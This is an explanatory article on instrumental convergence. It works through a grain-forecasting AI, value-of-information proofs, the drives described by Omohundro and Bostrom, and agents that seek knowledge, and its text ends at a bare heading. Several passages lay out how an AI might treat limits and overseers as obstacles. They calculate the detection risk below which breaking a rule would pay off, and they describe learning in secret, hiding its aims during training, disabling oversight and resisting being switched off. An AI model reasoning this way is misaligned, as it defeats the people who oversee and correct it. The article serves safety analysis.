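# Why capable AI systems may be pushed toward open-ended learning and self-modification

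## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Some AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that a capable AI system will tend to keep learning, change itself and gather resources, whatever task it is given, with few exceptions. They expect these tendencies to appear without anyone programming them in, because knowing more, thinking better and having more computing power or money help with nearly every task. They also argue that, if these tendencies are strong enough, a system that began with one narrow job could become a general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The outcome they fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the system.

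The argument uses a few terms from economics and philosophy. Suppose a ministry of agriculture builds an AI system whose only goal is to forecast each year's grain harvest as accurately as possible. The system is an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions according to how well they serve a goal. Accuracy is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Getting satellite pictures of the fields is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because the pictures improve its forecasts. These terms describe how the system chooses its actions and don't imply that it has feelings.

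An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will bring about. Theorists therefore describe its choices with *expected utility*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the utility function U gives every outcome a number. Say that accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Ground surveys reliably yield 80. Satellite pictures yield 90 under a clear sky and 50 under cloud, and the chance of a clear sky is 70%. The pictures then have an expected utility of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78, and the forecaster picks the surveys. Now let it obtain a program that can see through thin cloud, which raises the chance of a usable picture to 80%. The figure for the pictures becomes 82 and the choice flips. The program is worth two points of accuracy to the forecaster, and that is the whole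 of its interest in better software.

### The argument in six steps

For the forecaster, the argument runs like this.

1. Information helps with almost any goal. The harvest depends on rain and soil, but also on how much fertiliser farmers buy, which depends on gas prices, which depend on wars and trade policy. The useful facts have no natural border, so the pull is toward open-ended learning: learning with no fixed subject, stopping point or limit on means.
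2. Limits on learning then count as obstacles. A paywall, a cap on daily searches or a rule against opening private farm records lowers the expected accuracy of the forecast. A plan that gets round the limit scores higher than a plan that respects it, unless the goal itself gives weight to the limit.
3. The system can improve its own way of learning. A better statistical method helps with this year's harvest and with every later one. Changes that a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training), memory, tools or goals go by the name of self-modification.
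4. Learning and improvement use resources. The forecaster can do more of both if it gains computing power, data, money, energy or access beyond what the ministry granted, which is what resource acquisition means here.
5. Learning, self-modification and resources feed one another. Extra computing power lets the forecaster test more methods, and better methods may find cheaper computing power. If each improved version is also better at making the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 would end in an "intelligence explosion".
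6. The result is general and hard to control. A system that can model weather, markets, politics and its own software has skills that reach far beyond grain, and an official who wants to cut its budget or switch it off is now one more threat to accuracy.

Some of these steps are much more secure than others. The claim that information is useful is close to a theorem, at least under idealised conditions. A system needs far more to get round a limit, because its model of the world has to include the limit and what would follow from removing it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calls this capacity strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the program that beat champion Go players, lacks it. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the board, so it can't consider a plan to obtain more computers. Carlsmith points out that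 even a system that only predicts events, which might seem just as harmless, may do better if it plans what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

The argument in roughly this form goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was then working on self-improving software. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) names four "drives" that such systems would exhibit: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. An efficient system gets more out of the resources it has, and a creative one looks for new ways to raise its utility. Omohundro explains the reasoning in the accompanying lecture (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). Every computation and every physical task needs space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so an agent with more of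 these can better achieve almost any goal. He gives the example of a programmer who writes a chess program and discovers that it is trying to build a spaceship, because most of the resources are in space.

Omohundro also had to explain why a machine of unknown design should behave like the rational agent in economics textbooks. He started with the way inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose the forecaster prefers data supplier B to supplier A, C to B, and A to C, and pays a small fee for each switch. It will keep switching in a circle until its money runs out, and end with no better data than it had at the start. Theorems beginning with the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s show that an agent free of all such weaknesses must act as if it maximised expected utility. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that animals' surroundings expose. Omohundro argued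 that a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to find the rest in advance.

That inference needs more than the theorem. Harris's *Summary*, a digest of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, separates the inference into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. The theorem concerns only the second claim.

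The better-known statement is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. It defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and gives a longer list of them. According to the paper, goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves, clarify their goals, act more and more like rational economic agents, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

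A transcript from the following month, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), links self-improvement to control. It argues that a system that learns faster will perform better "forever", so the benefit of such a change is very large. If engineers deny the system access to its own machine code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build a separate program to run the improved computation. Omohundro called trying to prevent self-improvement hopeless and advised designers to work on the system's goals instead. But his example of the separate program supports less than he concluded, because it only gets around an aversion to one act, editing one's own code. An agent whose utility function counted any unapproved improvement as a loss, whether in itself or in a program it had built, would have no reason to build the separate program.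 Whether anyone can write or train such a goal is a separate, harder question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument the form that Carlsmith and others adopted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pairs two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a highly intelligent grain forecaster would come to care about human welfare instead. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five, which the table lists alongside Omohundro's drives.

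| List | Learning | Self-improvement | Resources | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, four drives | creativity | efficiency (better algorithms) | acquisition; efficiency | self-preservation |
| Omohundro, basic AI drives | modelling its own operation | improving itself | acquisition and efficient use | clear goals; rational behaviour; protection of the utility function; self-protection |
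| Bostrom, convergent goals | cognitive enhancement, which includes information | cognitive enhancement; technological perfection | resource acquisition | self-preservation; goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) |

None of these lists includes learning without limit. Bostrom gives the value of information one sentence in his main text, then spends several paragraphs on exceptions. For instance, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and gaining knowledge can take more resources than it is worth. He expects a very strong incentive for cognitive enhancement in one special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. The claim about open-ended learning is therefore an inference from the lists, and it relies heavily on the idea that learning,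 self-modification and resources reinforce one another.

Bostrom's version is also more cautious. Omohundro said in 2008 that almost every sufficiently powerful system would develop the drives, while Bostrom says only that many agents are likely to behave this way. He thinks that an agent loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs if it never meets a cunning bookmaker or declines to bet, and this weakens the case that agents will move toward perfect rationality. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return for reasons that would hold under almost any final goal, but nobody thinks they feel a drive to do it.

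Carlsmith adds that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, so facts about real systems could disprove it. A system might pursue a faulty goal skillfully and still never consider plans to gain power, perhaps because training had steered it away from them. He thinks this outcome is possible but fragile, since the system would have to keep overlooking something evident from its own model of the world. Critics of instrumental convergence go further and doubt that it supports any predictions about real systems.

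### Three sources of pressure

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote mainly about what a system would work out for itself. But a pressure here means anything that makes a behaviour more likely, so a system's training and its developers' choices can be pressures too. Suppose the ministry's engineers find in the logs that the forecaster has rented extra servers and copied a grain exporter's shipping records, although that day's instructions mentioned neither step.

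The system may have reached this plan by reasoning. In that case, its model of the world implied that shipping records would make the forecast more accurate and that the analysis needed more servers, so it chose the plan with the highest expected accuracy. The six steps describe this case.

Training could produce the same log entries without any such reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust the network so that the computations behind high scores gain influence. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a system that picks up trash. If grabbing earns reward whenever trash is in view, training strengthens the circuit that does the grabbing, even if the system has no long-term goal. Similarly, if versions of the forecaster that opened more files and used more servers scored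 better in training, those habits grew stronger. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a scenario about the near future of AI, raises the possibility that training leaves a system pursuing knowledge, power and resources as goals in themselves, because they are useful in so many settings. The forecaster would then collect records that don't improve the forecast.

People may also want a system to become more open-ended. For example, if a grain trader began to publish better forecasts than a ministry's, the ministry's managers might give their forecasting system a larger budget, a longer memory and standing permission to find whatever it needs. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report a disagreement about how far such choices will go. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI tools could automate AI research and reach superhuman intelligence without any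 component that plans toward a goal of its own. Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen worried that the incentives to turn specialised tools into general agents would be too strong to resist, especially among competing organisations. Carlsmith likewise puts most weight on usefulness in explaining why developers will build systems that plan.

Events since then fit the worry about incentives, at least at the leading companies. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it had built its "intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A report of the same title (Ammon News, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described these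 two objectives as the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. Here the push toward systems that can improve AI comes from a company's published plan, and it would exist even if no AI system were itself inclined that way.

The engineers need to know which explanation is right because the forecaster's behaviour next month depends on it. If the forecaster reasons from its goal, it will stop copying records once they no longer improve the forecast, but if the ministry blocks one route to useful records, it will look for another, including routes that nobody saw in training. If the copying is a trained habit, it may continue when it is useless, and even a simple block may stop it. If the managers are driving the expansion, it will depend on their budget and what their rivals do.

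The remedies also differ. If the cause is the system's reasoning, a barrier alone is weak. The ministry has to change the goal so that exceeding permissions lowers the system's expected utility, or keep the means of getting round the barrier out of the system's reach. If the cause is a habit, the ministry can change what training rewards and test the system in unfamiliar conditions. Neither remedy helps much if the managers keep ordering more autonomy. Limiting those orders requires rules, budgets or an agreement with competitors.

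Engineers cannot tell which case they face from good behaviour during training alone. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, describes several kinds of system that would act identically during training. One seeks reward. Another seeks long-term power and earns reward only to reach deployment, when people put it to real use. A third has a mix of narrow habits that happen to score well. Once deployed, the power-seeker might disable oversight, while the system with narrow habits might behave much as before. Developers can sometimes tell such systems apart with an experiment that credibly offers high reward for harmful behaviour. A pure reward-seeker takes the offer, even though it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas a system that wants lasting influence has reason to decline and hide its aim.

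The three sources also interact, since developers design the training, and training may produce a system that reasons about its goals. The follow-up essay concedes that the selection model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations. Developers also push against autonomy by testing systems before release. A forecaster that copies private records during those tests may never be delivered to the ministry.

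## Why is information useful for almost any goal, and when does its value run out?

The claim that information helps with almost any goal rests on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it acts. Good proved that for an agent that maximises expected utility, this value is never negative if the information is free. The value is positive whenever something the agent might learn would lead it to a better choice.

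This is because the agent can always ignore what it learns. If the grain forecaster was going to use ground surveys, it can read a free weather report and still use the surveys.

### The proof

Suppose an agent must choose one action *a* and doesn't know which state *s* the world is in. Before choosing, it can run a free test with several possible results *e*. For each result and each action, write

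g(*e*, *a*) = Σ P(*s* and *e*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*.

This is the part of the action's expected utility that comes from cases where the test gives result *e*. Adding these parts over all results gives the action's total expected utility.

1. Without the test, the agent has to pick a single action for all cases. It picks the one with the largest total, *a\**, and expects Σ g(*e*, *a\**), summed over the results.
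2. With the test, it can pick a different action after each result. It expects Σ max g(*e*, *a*), where "max" means the largest value that any action gives for that result.
3. After every result, *a\** is still available. So for each *e*, max g(*e*, *a*) is at least g(*e*, *a\**).
4. Adding up over the results, the total with the test is at least the total without it. The two are equal only if *a\** remains a best choice after every result that could occur.

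In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income. If it can choose the best tax system for each state separately, it will do at least as well as with a single system for the whole country, because it could still choose the same system everywhere.

Others found the result before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to a note that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left unpublished when he died in 1930.

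The theorem concerns expected value, so a true piece of information may still leave an agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so this person plans to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining and go out, but it's windy, so they get 6 instead of 8. Such losses can happen under the theorem, but they can't outweigh the gains when the agent weights both by their probabilities.

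### The most that information can be worth

Suppose the forecaster must choose a method for estimating one province's harvest. Method A adds 10 points of accuracy if the farmers sowed early (S) and nothing if they didn't. Method B adds 6 points either way. The probability of S is 0.5, so A's expected gain is 5 points and the forecaster picks B.

The forecaster now gets a free test for early sowing that is right 80% of the time, whether or not S is true. Half the time, the test indicates S. The probability of S is then 0.8, so A is worth 8 and the forecaster switches to A. The other half of the time, the forecaster stays with B and gets 6. The average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, so the test is worth 1 point.

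| Test | Choice if the test indicates S | Choice if it doesn't | Expected payoff | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B (6) | B (6) | 6 | – |
| 60% accurate | A or B (6 either way) | B (6) | 6 | 0 |
| 80% accurate | A (8) | B (6) | 7 | 1 |
| Perfect | A (10) | B (6) | 8 | 2 |

The forecaster learns something about the sowing from the 60% test, but even its most encouraging result makes A only as good as B, so the test can't improve the choice. For any accuracy *q* above 0.6, the test is worth 5*q* − 3 points.

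Information that is worthless alone can be valuable in combination with other information, so an agent can't always dismiss it. If the forecaster runs two independent 60% tests, there is a 0.26 probability that both will indicate S. If they do, the probability of S rises to about 0.69, which makes A the better method, and the pair of tests is worth 0.24 points. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a benchmark of planning tasks. In one task, an AI agent had to plan shared rides of no more than 25 minutes each. An agent that knew only the existing records lost nothing by not knowing this limit. But once it knew the other hidden facts, not knowing the limit could leave even the safest plan 14% longer than necessary.

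There is still a ceiling. A perfect test lets the forecaster choose the best method in each state, and no source of information can do better than that. In general, the most that information about a decision can be worth is

Σ P(*s*) × max U(*a*, *s*) − max Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where "max" again means the best available action. The first part is the expected payoff if the agent will know the state before it chooses. The second is the expected payoff if it must choose now. For the forecaster, this is 8 − 6 = 2. It would never give up more than 2 points for information about this decision, whether the source is a phone call to a farmer or a fleet of satellites. Once it knows whether the farmers sowed early, every other fact in the world is worth nothing to it here, unless it values knowledge for its own sake.

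The usefulness of information is therefore not enough to produce open-ended learning. The forecaster may look into fertiliser prices, gas prices and wars because they affect the harvest, but it has no reason to continue once nothing it could find would change its estimate.

### What would keep an agent learning?

The maximum value of information rises when a decision is repeated. If the forecaster faces the same choice every year for *n* years, with new sowing each spring, a perfect test each year is worth 2*n* points in total. Improving the test's accuracy from 80% to 100% adds a point every year, so a better way of testing is also worth more over a longer run. If the forecaster weights each year at 90% of the year before, even an endless run of perfect tests is worth only 20 points. If it weights all years equally, the total has no upper limit.

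But repetition alone doesn't keep an agent learning. If S is a permanent fact about the soil, one perfect test settles the question for every later year. The forecaster would pay much more for that test than for one that informed a single decision, but it would then stop testing. To keep learning, it needs new questions. It may also need to prepare for questions it can't foresee. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when an agent doesn't know which decision it will face, provided it takes the decision into account once it learns of it. This gives a general-purpose assistant a reason to learn about many subjects before anyone asks about them.

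The value of more information also depends on the goal. If accuracy is scored out of 100 and the forecaster already scores 98, more information can add at most 2 points. A system that tries to grow as much grain as possible has no such limit, since each discovery about seeds or soil may allow a larger harvest.

An agent may also never become completely certain. Suppose the forecaster has good evidence for S and now gives it probability *p*, well above 0.6. It will use method A, and a further perfect check is worth 6 × (1 − *p*) points, which is 0.06 at 99% confidence and 0.006 at 99.9%. Because the value never quite reaches zero, an agent could go on checking forever if perfect checks carried no penalty. But if each check subtracts 0.01 points, the forecaster stops when it is about 99.8% sure. Uncertainty supports continued learning much better when new uncertainty keeps arising, as it does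 with weather and markets.

How strongly the theorem supports a prediction of open-ended learning depends heavily on the task. A system that manages an investment fund year after year and always prefers more profit meets all of these conditions, while an assistant that books a single flight barely meets any of them.

### Exceptions to the theorem

Good's proof rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the information takes no resources to get, getting it changes nothing else that matters, and the agent will use it well.

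**Information that isn't free or arrives late.** Ahmed and Salow point out that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. If taking the 80% test deducts 1.5 points from the forecaster's score, the forecaster should decline it, because it is worth only 1 point. A perfect test is worth nothing if the result arrives after the forecast is due. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shows that free information never shrinks an agent's set of options, but accepts that real information is almost never literally free.

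This exception applies to every AI system, since searching and computing take time and energy, and asking questions takes up other people's time. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a method for an AI agent to weigh what is at stake in a task against the burden of asking its user another question. However, these demands are a weak reason to expect restraint in the long run, because cheaper computing would make more information worth gathering.

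Information can leave people worse off when their rivals react to it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a game in which two players guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first player's guess. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best by naming the opposite colour, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each gets only $2.

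Now suppose that only the first player knows the colour. If the second player is aware of this, they do best to copy the first player's guess, and each gets $2. Knowing the colour has cost the first player a dollar, but only because the second player is aware of it. If the second player were unaware, they would name the opposite colour as before, and the first player would collect $6.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. He proves that if both situations are treated as parts of one larger game, a player can't end up worse off when only that player's information improves. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that more information also can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

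AI systems that trade, negotiate or work under supervision deal with others who react to what the systems know. Those reactions could lead a system to avoid some information. They could equally give it a reason to learn in secret, which is worse for the people who supervise it.

Information can do harm when it prevents people from agreeing to share a risk. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their harvests, with equal odds for each. A harvest is worth 100, and both would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, so they are willing to sign a contract to split the surviving harvest. If a forecaster announces whose field the hail will hit before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse. Before the announcement, both farmers would have preferred that it not be made. If they have already signed a binding contract, the announcement does no harm.

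Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with making a similar observation about traders in 1971, and tests whether AI agents notice when looking would remove one of their options. The experiment uses 60 short stories in which the agent may read records and then travel back in time to change the past, but an invented rule prevents it from changing anything it has read about. In one story, a dance can take place only if a dragon head was loaded onto a van. Looking at a photograph of the hall cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%, because the photo will probably show the head still on its stand.

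In the 30 stories where the best policy was to leave such a record alone, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. A reminder under every record that reading it could rule out some changes cut their rates to between 1% and 6%. These models could follow the rule but often looked without considering it. The rule is artificial, but some real observations also have consequences. For example, opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the sample.

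**Agents that do not maximise expected utility.** Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953, and no expected-utility maximiser could show it.

Suppose such a person can find out, before choosing, whether their ticket is above 89. If it is, both decisions offer the same choice: £1 million for certain, or £5 million unless the ticket is number 90. Whichever option they would then choose conflicts with one of their original preferences. So, as Pettigrew explains, they will prefer not to know in at least one of the two decisions.

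Agents that maximise expected utility in a different way may refuse free information. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it is evidence for, so it recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the money is there. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, observes that an agent following this theory would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and agents who do that usually find the closed box empty. The case is more realistic for software than for people, because a developer can run a copy of an AI system to predict what it will do.

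Misreading evidence can also do harm. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. When asked about the colour, its owner says "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet on teal wins 3 points if right and loses 2 if wrong. Without asking, a listener should decline the bet, because it loses a third of a point on average. A listener who asks and takes the answer at face value will give teal a 50% chance whichever answer they hear, so they will always accept. Someone who knew the owner's habits would realise that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and would gain from asking. AI agents face this problem when they read web pages or messages without considering why someone chose to show them that material.

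Today's language models depart from the theory more plainly. Tang and colleagues gave four leading models planning tasks with missing facts. Some of these facts would change the best plan, while others only sounded as though they would. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Zhang cites other work which found that language models spend resources on checks that can't affect their decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing simple grid games often represented the relevant facts and values more reliably than they acted on them.

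These models are therefore poor examples of the agent in Good's theorem, because they miss information it would seek and collect information it would ignore. The theorem gives no reason for the useless checks, but a habit of looking things up, acquired in training, could explain them. The gap between the models and this agent may be temporary. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, found that many language models asked less informative questions than people did in a game based on Battleship. When the models used the researchers' method for choosing questions, they reached up to 94% of the achievable maximum.

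### When does a limit on learning become an obstacle?

Suppose the ministry forbids the forecaster from opening farmers' private sowing records, which would reveal whether S is true. The rule is an obstacle only if the records could change the forecaster's choice and it can't get the same information in a permitted way. It will try to get around the rule only if it knows a workable method, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and its goal gives the rule too little weight to change the decision.

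Whether opening the records raises the forecaster's expected score also depends on how people may respond. Its expected score is 6 points if it obeys the rule against opening them, and 8 if it opens them and nobody notices. Suppose officials detect the breach with probability *q* and switch the system off at once, so that it scores nothing. The expected score from breaking the rule is then 8 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 6 only if the chance of detection is below 25%.

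A longer future can make the forecaster less willing to break the rule. Suppose it expects to work for ten years, and one breach would reveal only the first year's sowing. Obeying the rule is worth 60 points, and an undetected breach is worth 62. The forecaster now has a reason to break the rule only if the chance of detection is below about 3%, because it would risk ten years of forecasts for a gain of 2 points. But if one breach would open the records for all ten years, an undetected breach is worth 80, and the threshold returns to 25%.

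Building respect for the rule into the goal has a similar weakness. If the forecaster's utility function subtracts 3 points for a breach that would gain it 2, the forecaster will obey even if it is certain that nobody would find out. But ten years of access is worth 20 points, so the same penalty would not deter it. A fixed penalty that is large enough for a short task may therefore be too small for a long one. Designers could avoid this by making the penalty grow with what the system could gain, or by ruling out the breach altogether.

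## What happens when learning is itself the goal?

The grain forecaster stops learning once nothing it could find would change its choice. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would have no reason to stop there. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) defined such an agent mathematically. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it needs no teacher and no rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, explains that this goal is appealing because rewards are arbitrary, whereas knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has fixed the agent's hypotheses and their starting probabilities.

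### Surprise and information

The two main kinds of knowledge-seeking agents are entropy-seekers, which seek out observations they find hard to predict, and information-seekers, which seek out observations that change their beliefs about how the world works.

Both begin with a set of hypotheses. For each hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu), *w*(ν) is the probability the agent gives it, and ν(*e* | *a*) is the probability of observing *e* after action *a* if the hypothesis is true. The agent's overall prediction, ξ (xi), is the weighted average:

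ξ(*e* | *a*) = Σ *w*(ν) × ν(*e* | *a*), summed over the hypotheses.

The entropy-seeker picks the action with the highest expected surprise, or entropy:

H(*a*) = −Σ ξ(*e* | *a*) × log₂ ξ(*e* | *a*), summed over the possible observations.

The information-seeker picks the action with the highest expected information gain:

G(*a*) = Σ ξ(*e* | *a*) × [Σ *w*(ν | *a*, *e*) × log₂ (*w*(ν | *a*, *e*) / *w*(ν))].

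The outer sum runs over observations and the inner sum over hypotheses. The term *w*(ν | *a*, *e*) is the agent's updated probability for ν after doing *a* and observing *e*. If an observation changes none of these probabilities, every logarithm is zero and the agent gains no information. Both quantities are measured in bits, where 1 bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the full definitions, in which the agent adds up surprise or information over a whole plan.

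Suppose the agent can toss one of two coins. It knows that coin 1 is fair. Coin 2 is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds.

Coin 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent already knows everything about the coin, so it learns nothing about it from the toss. Coin 2 lands heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Tails would prove that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. Heads would raise the probability of a two-headed coin only from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The expected gain is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.31 bits.

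| Toss | Entropy | Part that is noise | Part that is information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Coin 2 | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits |

The entropy-seeker therefore tosses coin 1, and the information-seeker tosses coin 2. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that entropy mixes the agent's own uncertainty with noise in the environment, and that learning can reduce only the uncertainty. This distinction hardly matters in worlds without randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in such worlds each agent eventually acts as well as possible by its own standards.

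The gap between the two agents widens with time. The entropy-seeker gets 1 bit of surprise from every toss of coin 1, forever. The information-seeker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about coin 2, so it can expect to gain at most 1 bit from that coin, no matter how many tosses it makes. Likewise, if an information-seeker's initial uncertainty about the whole world is finite, so is the amount it can expect to learn.

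But a finite total doesn't make the agent stop. Unlike the forecaster, an information-seeker has no other use for its time, so it will pursue even a thousandth of a bit if nothing better is available. It will also ignore a rule against opening private records, unless breaking the rule would reduce what it can learn later.

### An agent that tries everything

Most learning agents also have another goal, so they must divide their time between exploring and using what they already know. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality, a natural standard for such agents, requires so much exploration that they end up destroyed or incapacitated.

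In their setting, an agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, over and over. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the future reward that it can be expected to bring, scaled so that 1 means perfect reward forever. An agent is strongly *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could generate,

V\*(*h*) − V(*h*) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

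Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, V\* is the value of the best possible policy from that point on, and V is the value of the agent's own policy. So whatever world the agent is in, it must end up doing as well as any policy could from its current position. An agent stuck in a pit meets this standard if no policy could get it out.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real environment offers no permanent, near-perfect reward, though it may still give perfect rewards now and then. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. They prove by contradiction that the agent must then try everything.

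1. Suppose that an agent keeps passing a red button. It presses the button five times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until the sixth press, after which every reward is perfect. A computer program could generate this world, so the agent has to do well there too.
3. The agent never presses the button a sixth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds, and it behaves the same way in both.
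4. In the second world, it therefore passes up perfect rewards forever. Its actual rewards fall short of that, because the real world contains no heaven. The gap between V\* and V never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

The argument works for any number of presses and for any plan, however long, that a program could specify. An asymptotically optimal agent must repeatedly try every such plan in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

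If each attempt at one of these plans has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. If ε is 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call that outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can no longer do anything dangerous has usually lost most of its other abilities. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose performance only has to become optimal on average.

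The theorem also covers events other than the agent's own destruction. The agent poisoning the reservoir, for example, must either happen or become permanently out of reach.

No real system meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns infinite time and doesn't predict when the disaster will come. Developers also don't need to demand good performance in every world that a program could generate, including worlds where the sixth press of a button brings an enormous reward. As a child, one of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested the idea, as an asymptotically optimal agent eventually would have.

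An agent that maximises expected utility can make the same decision. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two levers. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. At the start, trying the uncertain lever once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if it tries that lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never give a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of another attempt is then at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries the lever again.

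The theorem does show that cleverness alone can't make an agent's exploration both complete and safe. Much reinforcement learning research hides this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. The assumption is reasonable in a video game that restarts, but not for an agent with access to a power grid. That agent's knowledge of the dangers has to come from something other than trial and error, such as human writing, explicit rules or a human mentor.

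*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) seems to reach the opposite result. It finds that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps because a trap would end its learning. Since the agent doesn't have to guarantee good rewards in every possible world, it can leave a suspicious button alone and learn to predict what the button would do without pressing it. The agent's goal therefore gives it a reason to stay in existence, which makes it more durable than an agent that tries everything, and possibly harder to switch off.

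### Curiosity rewards and empowerment

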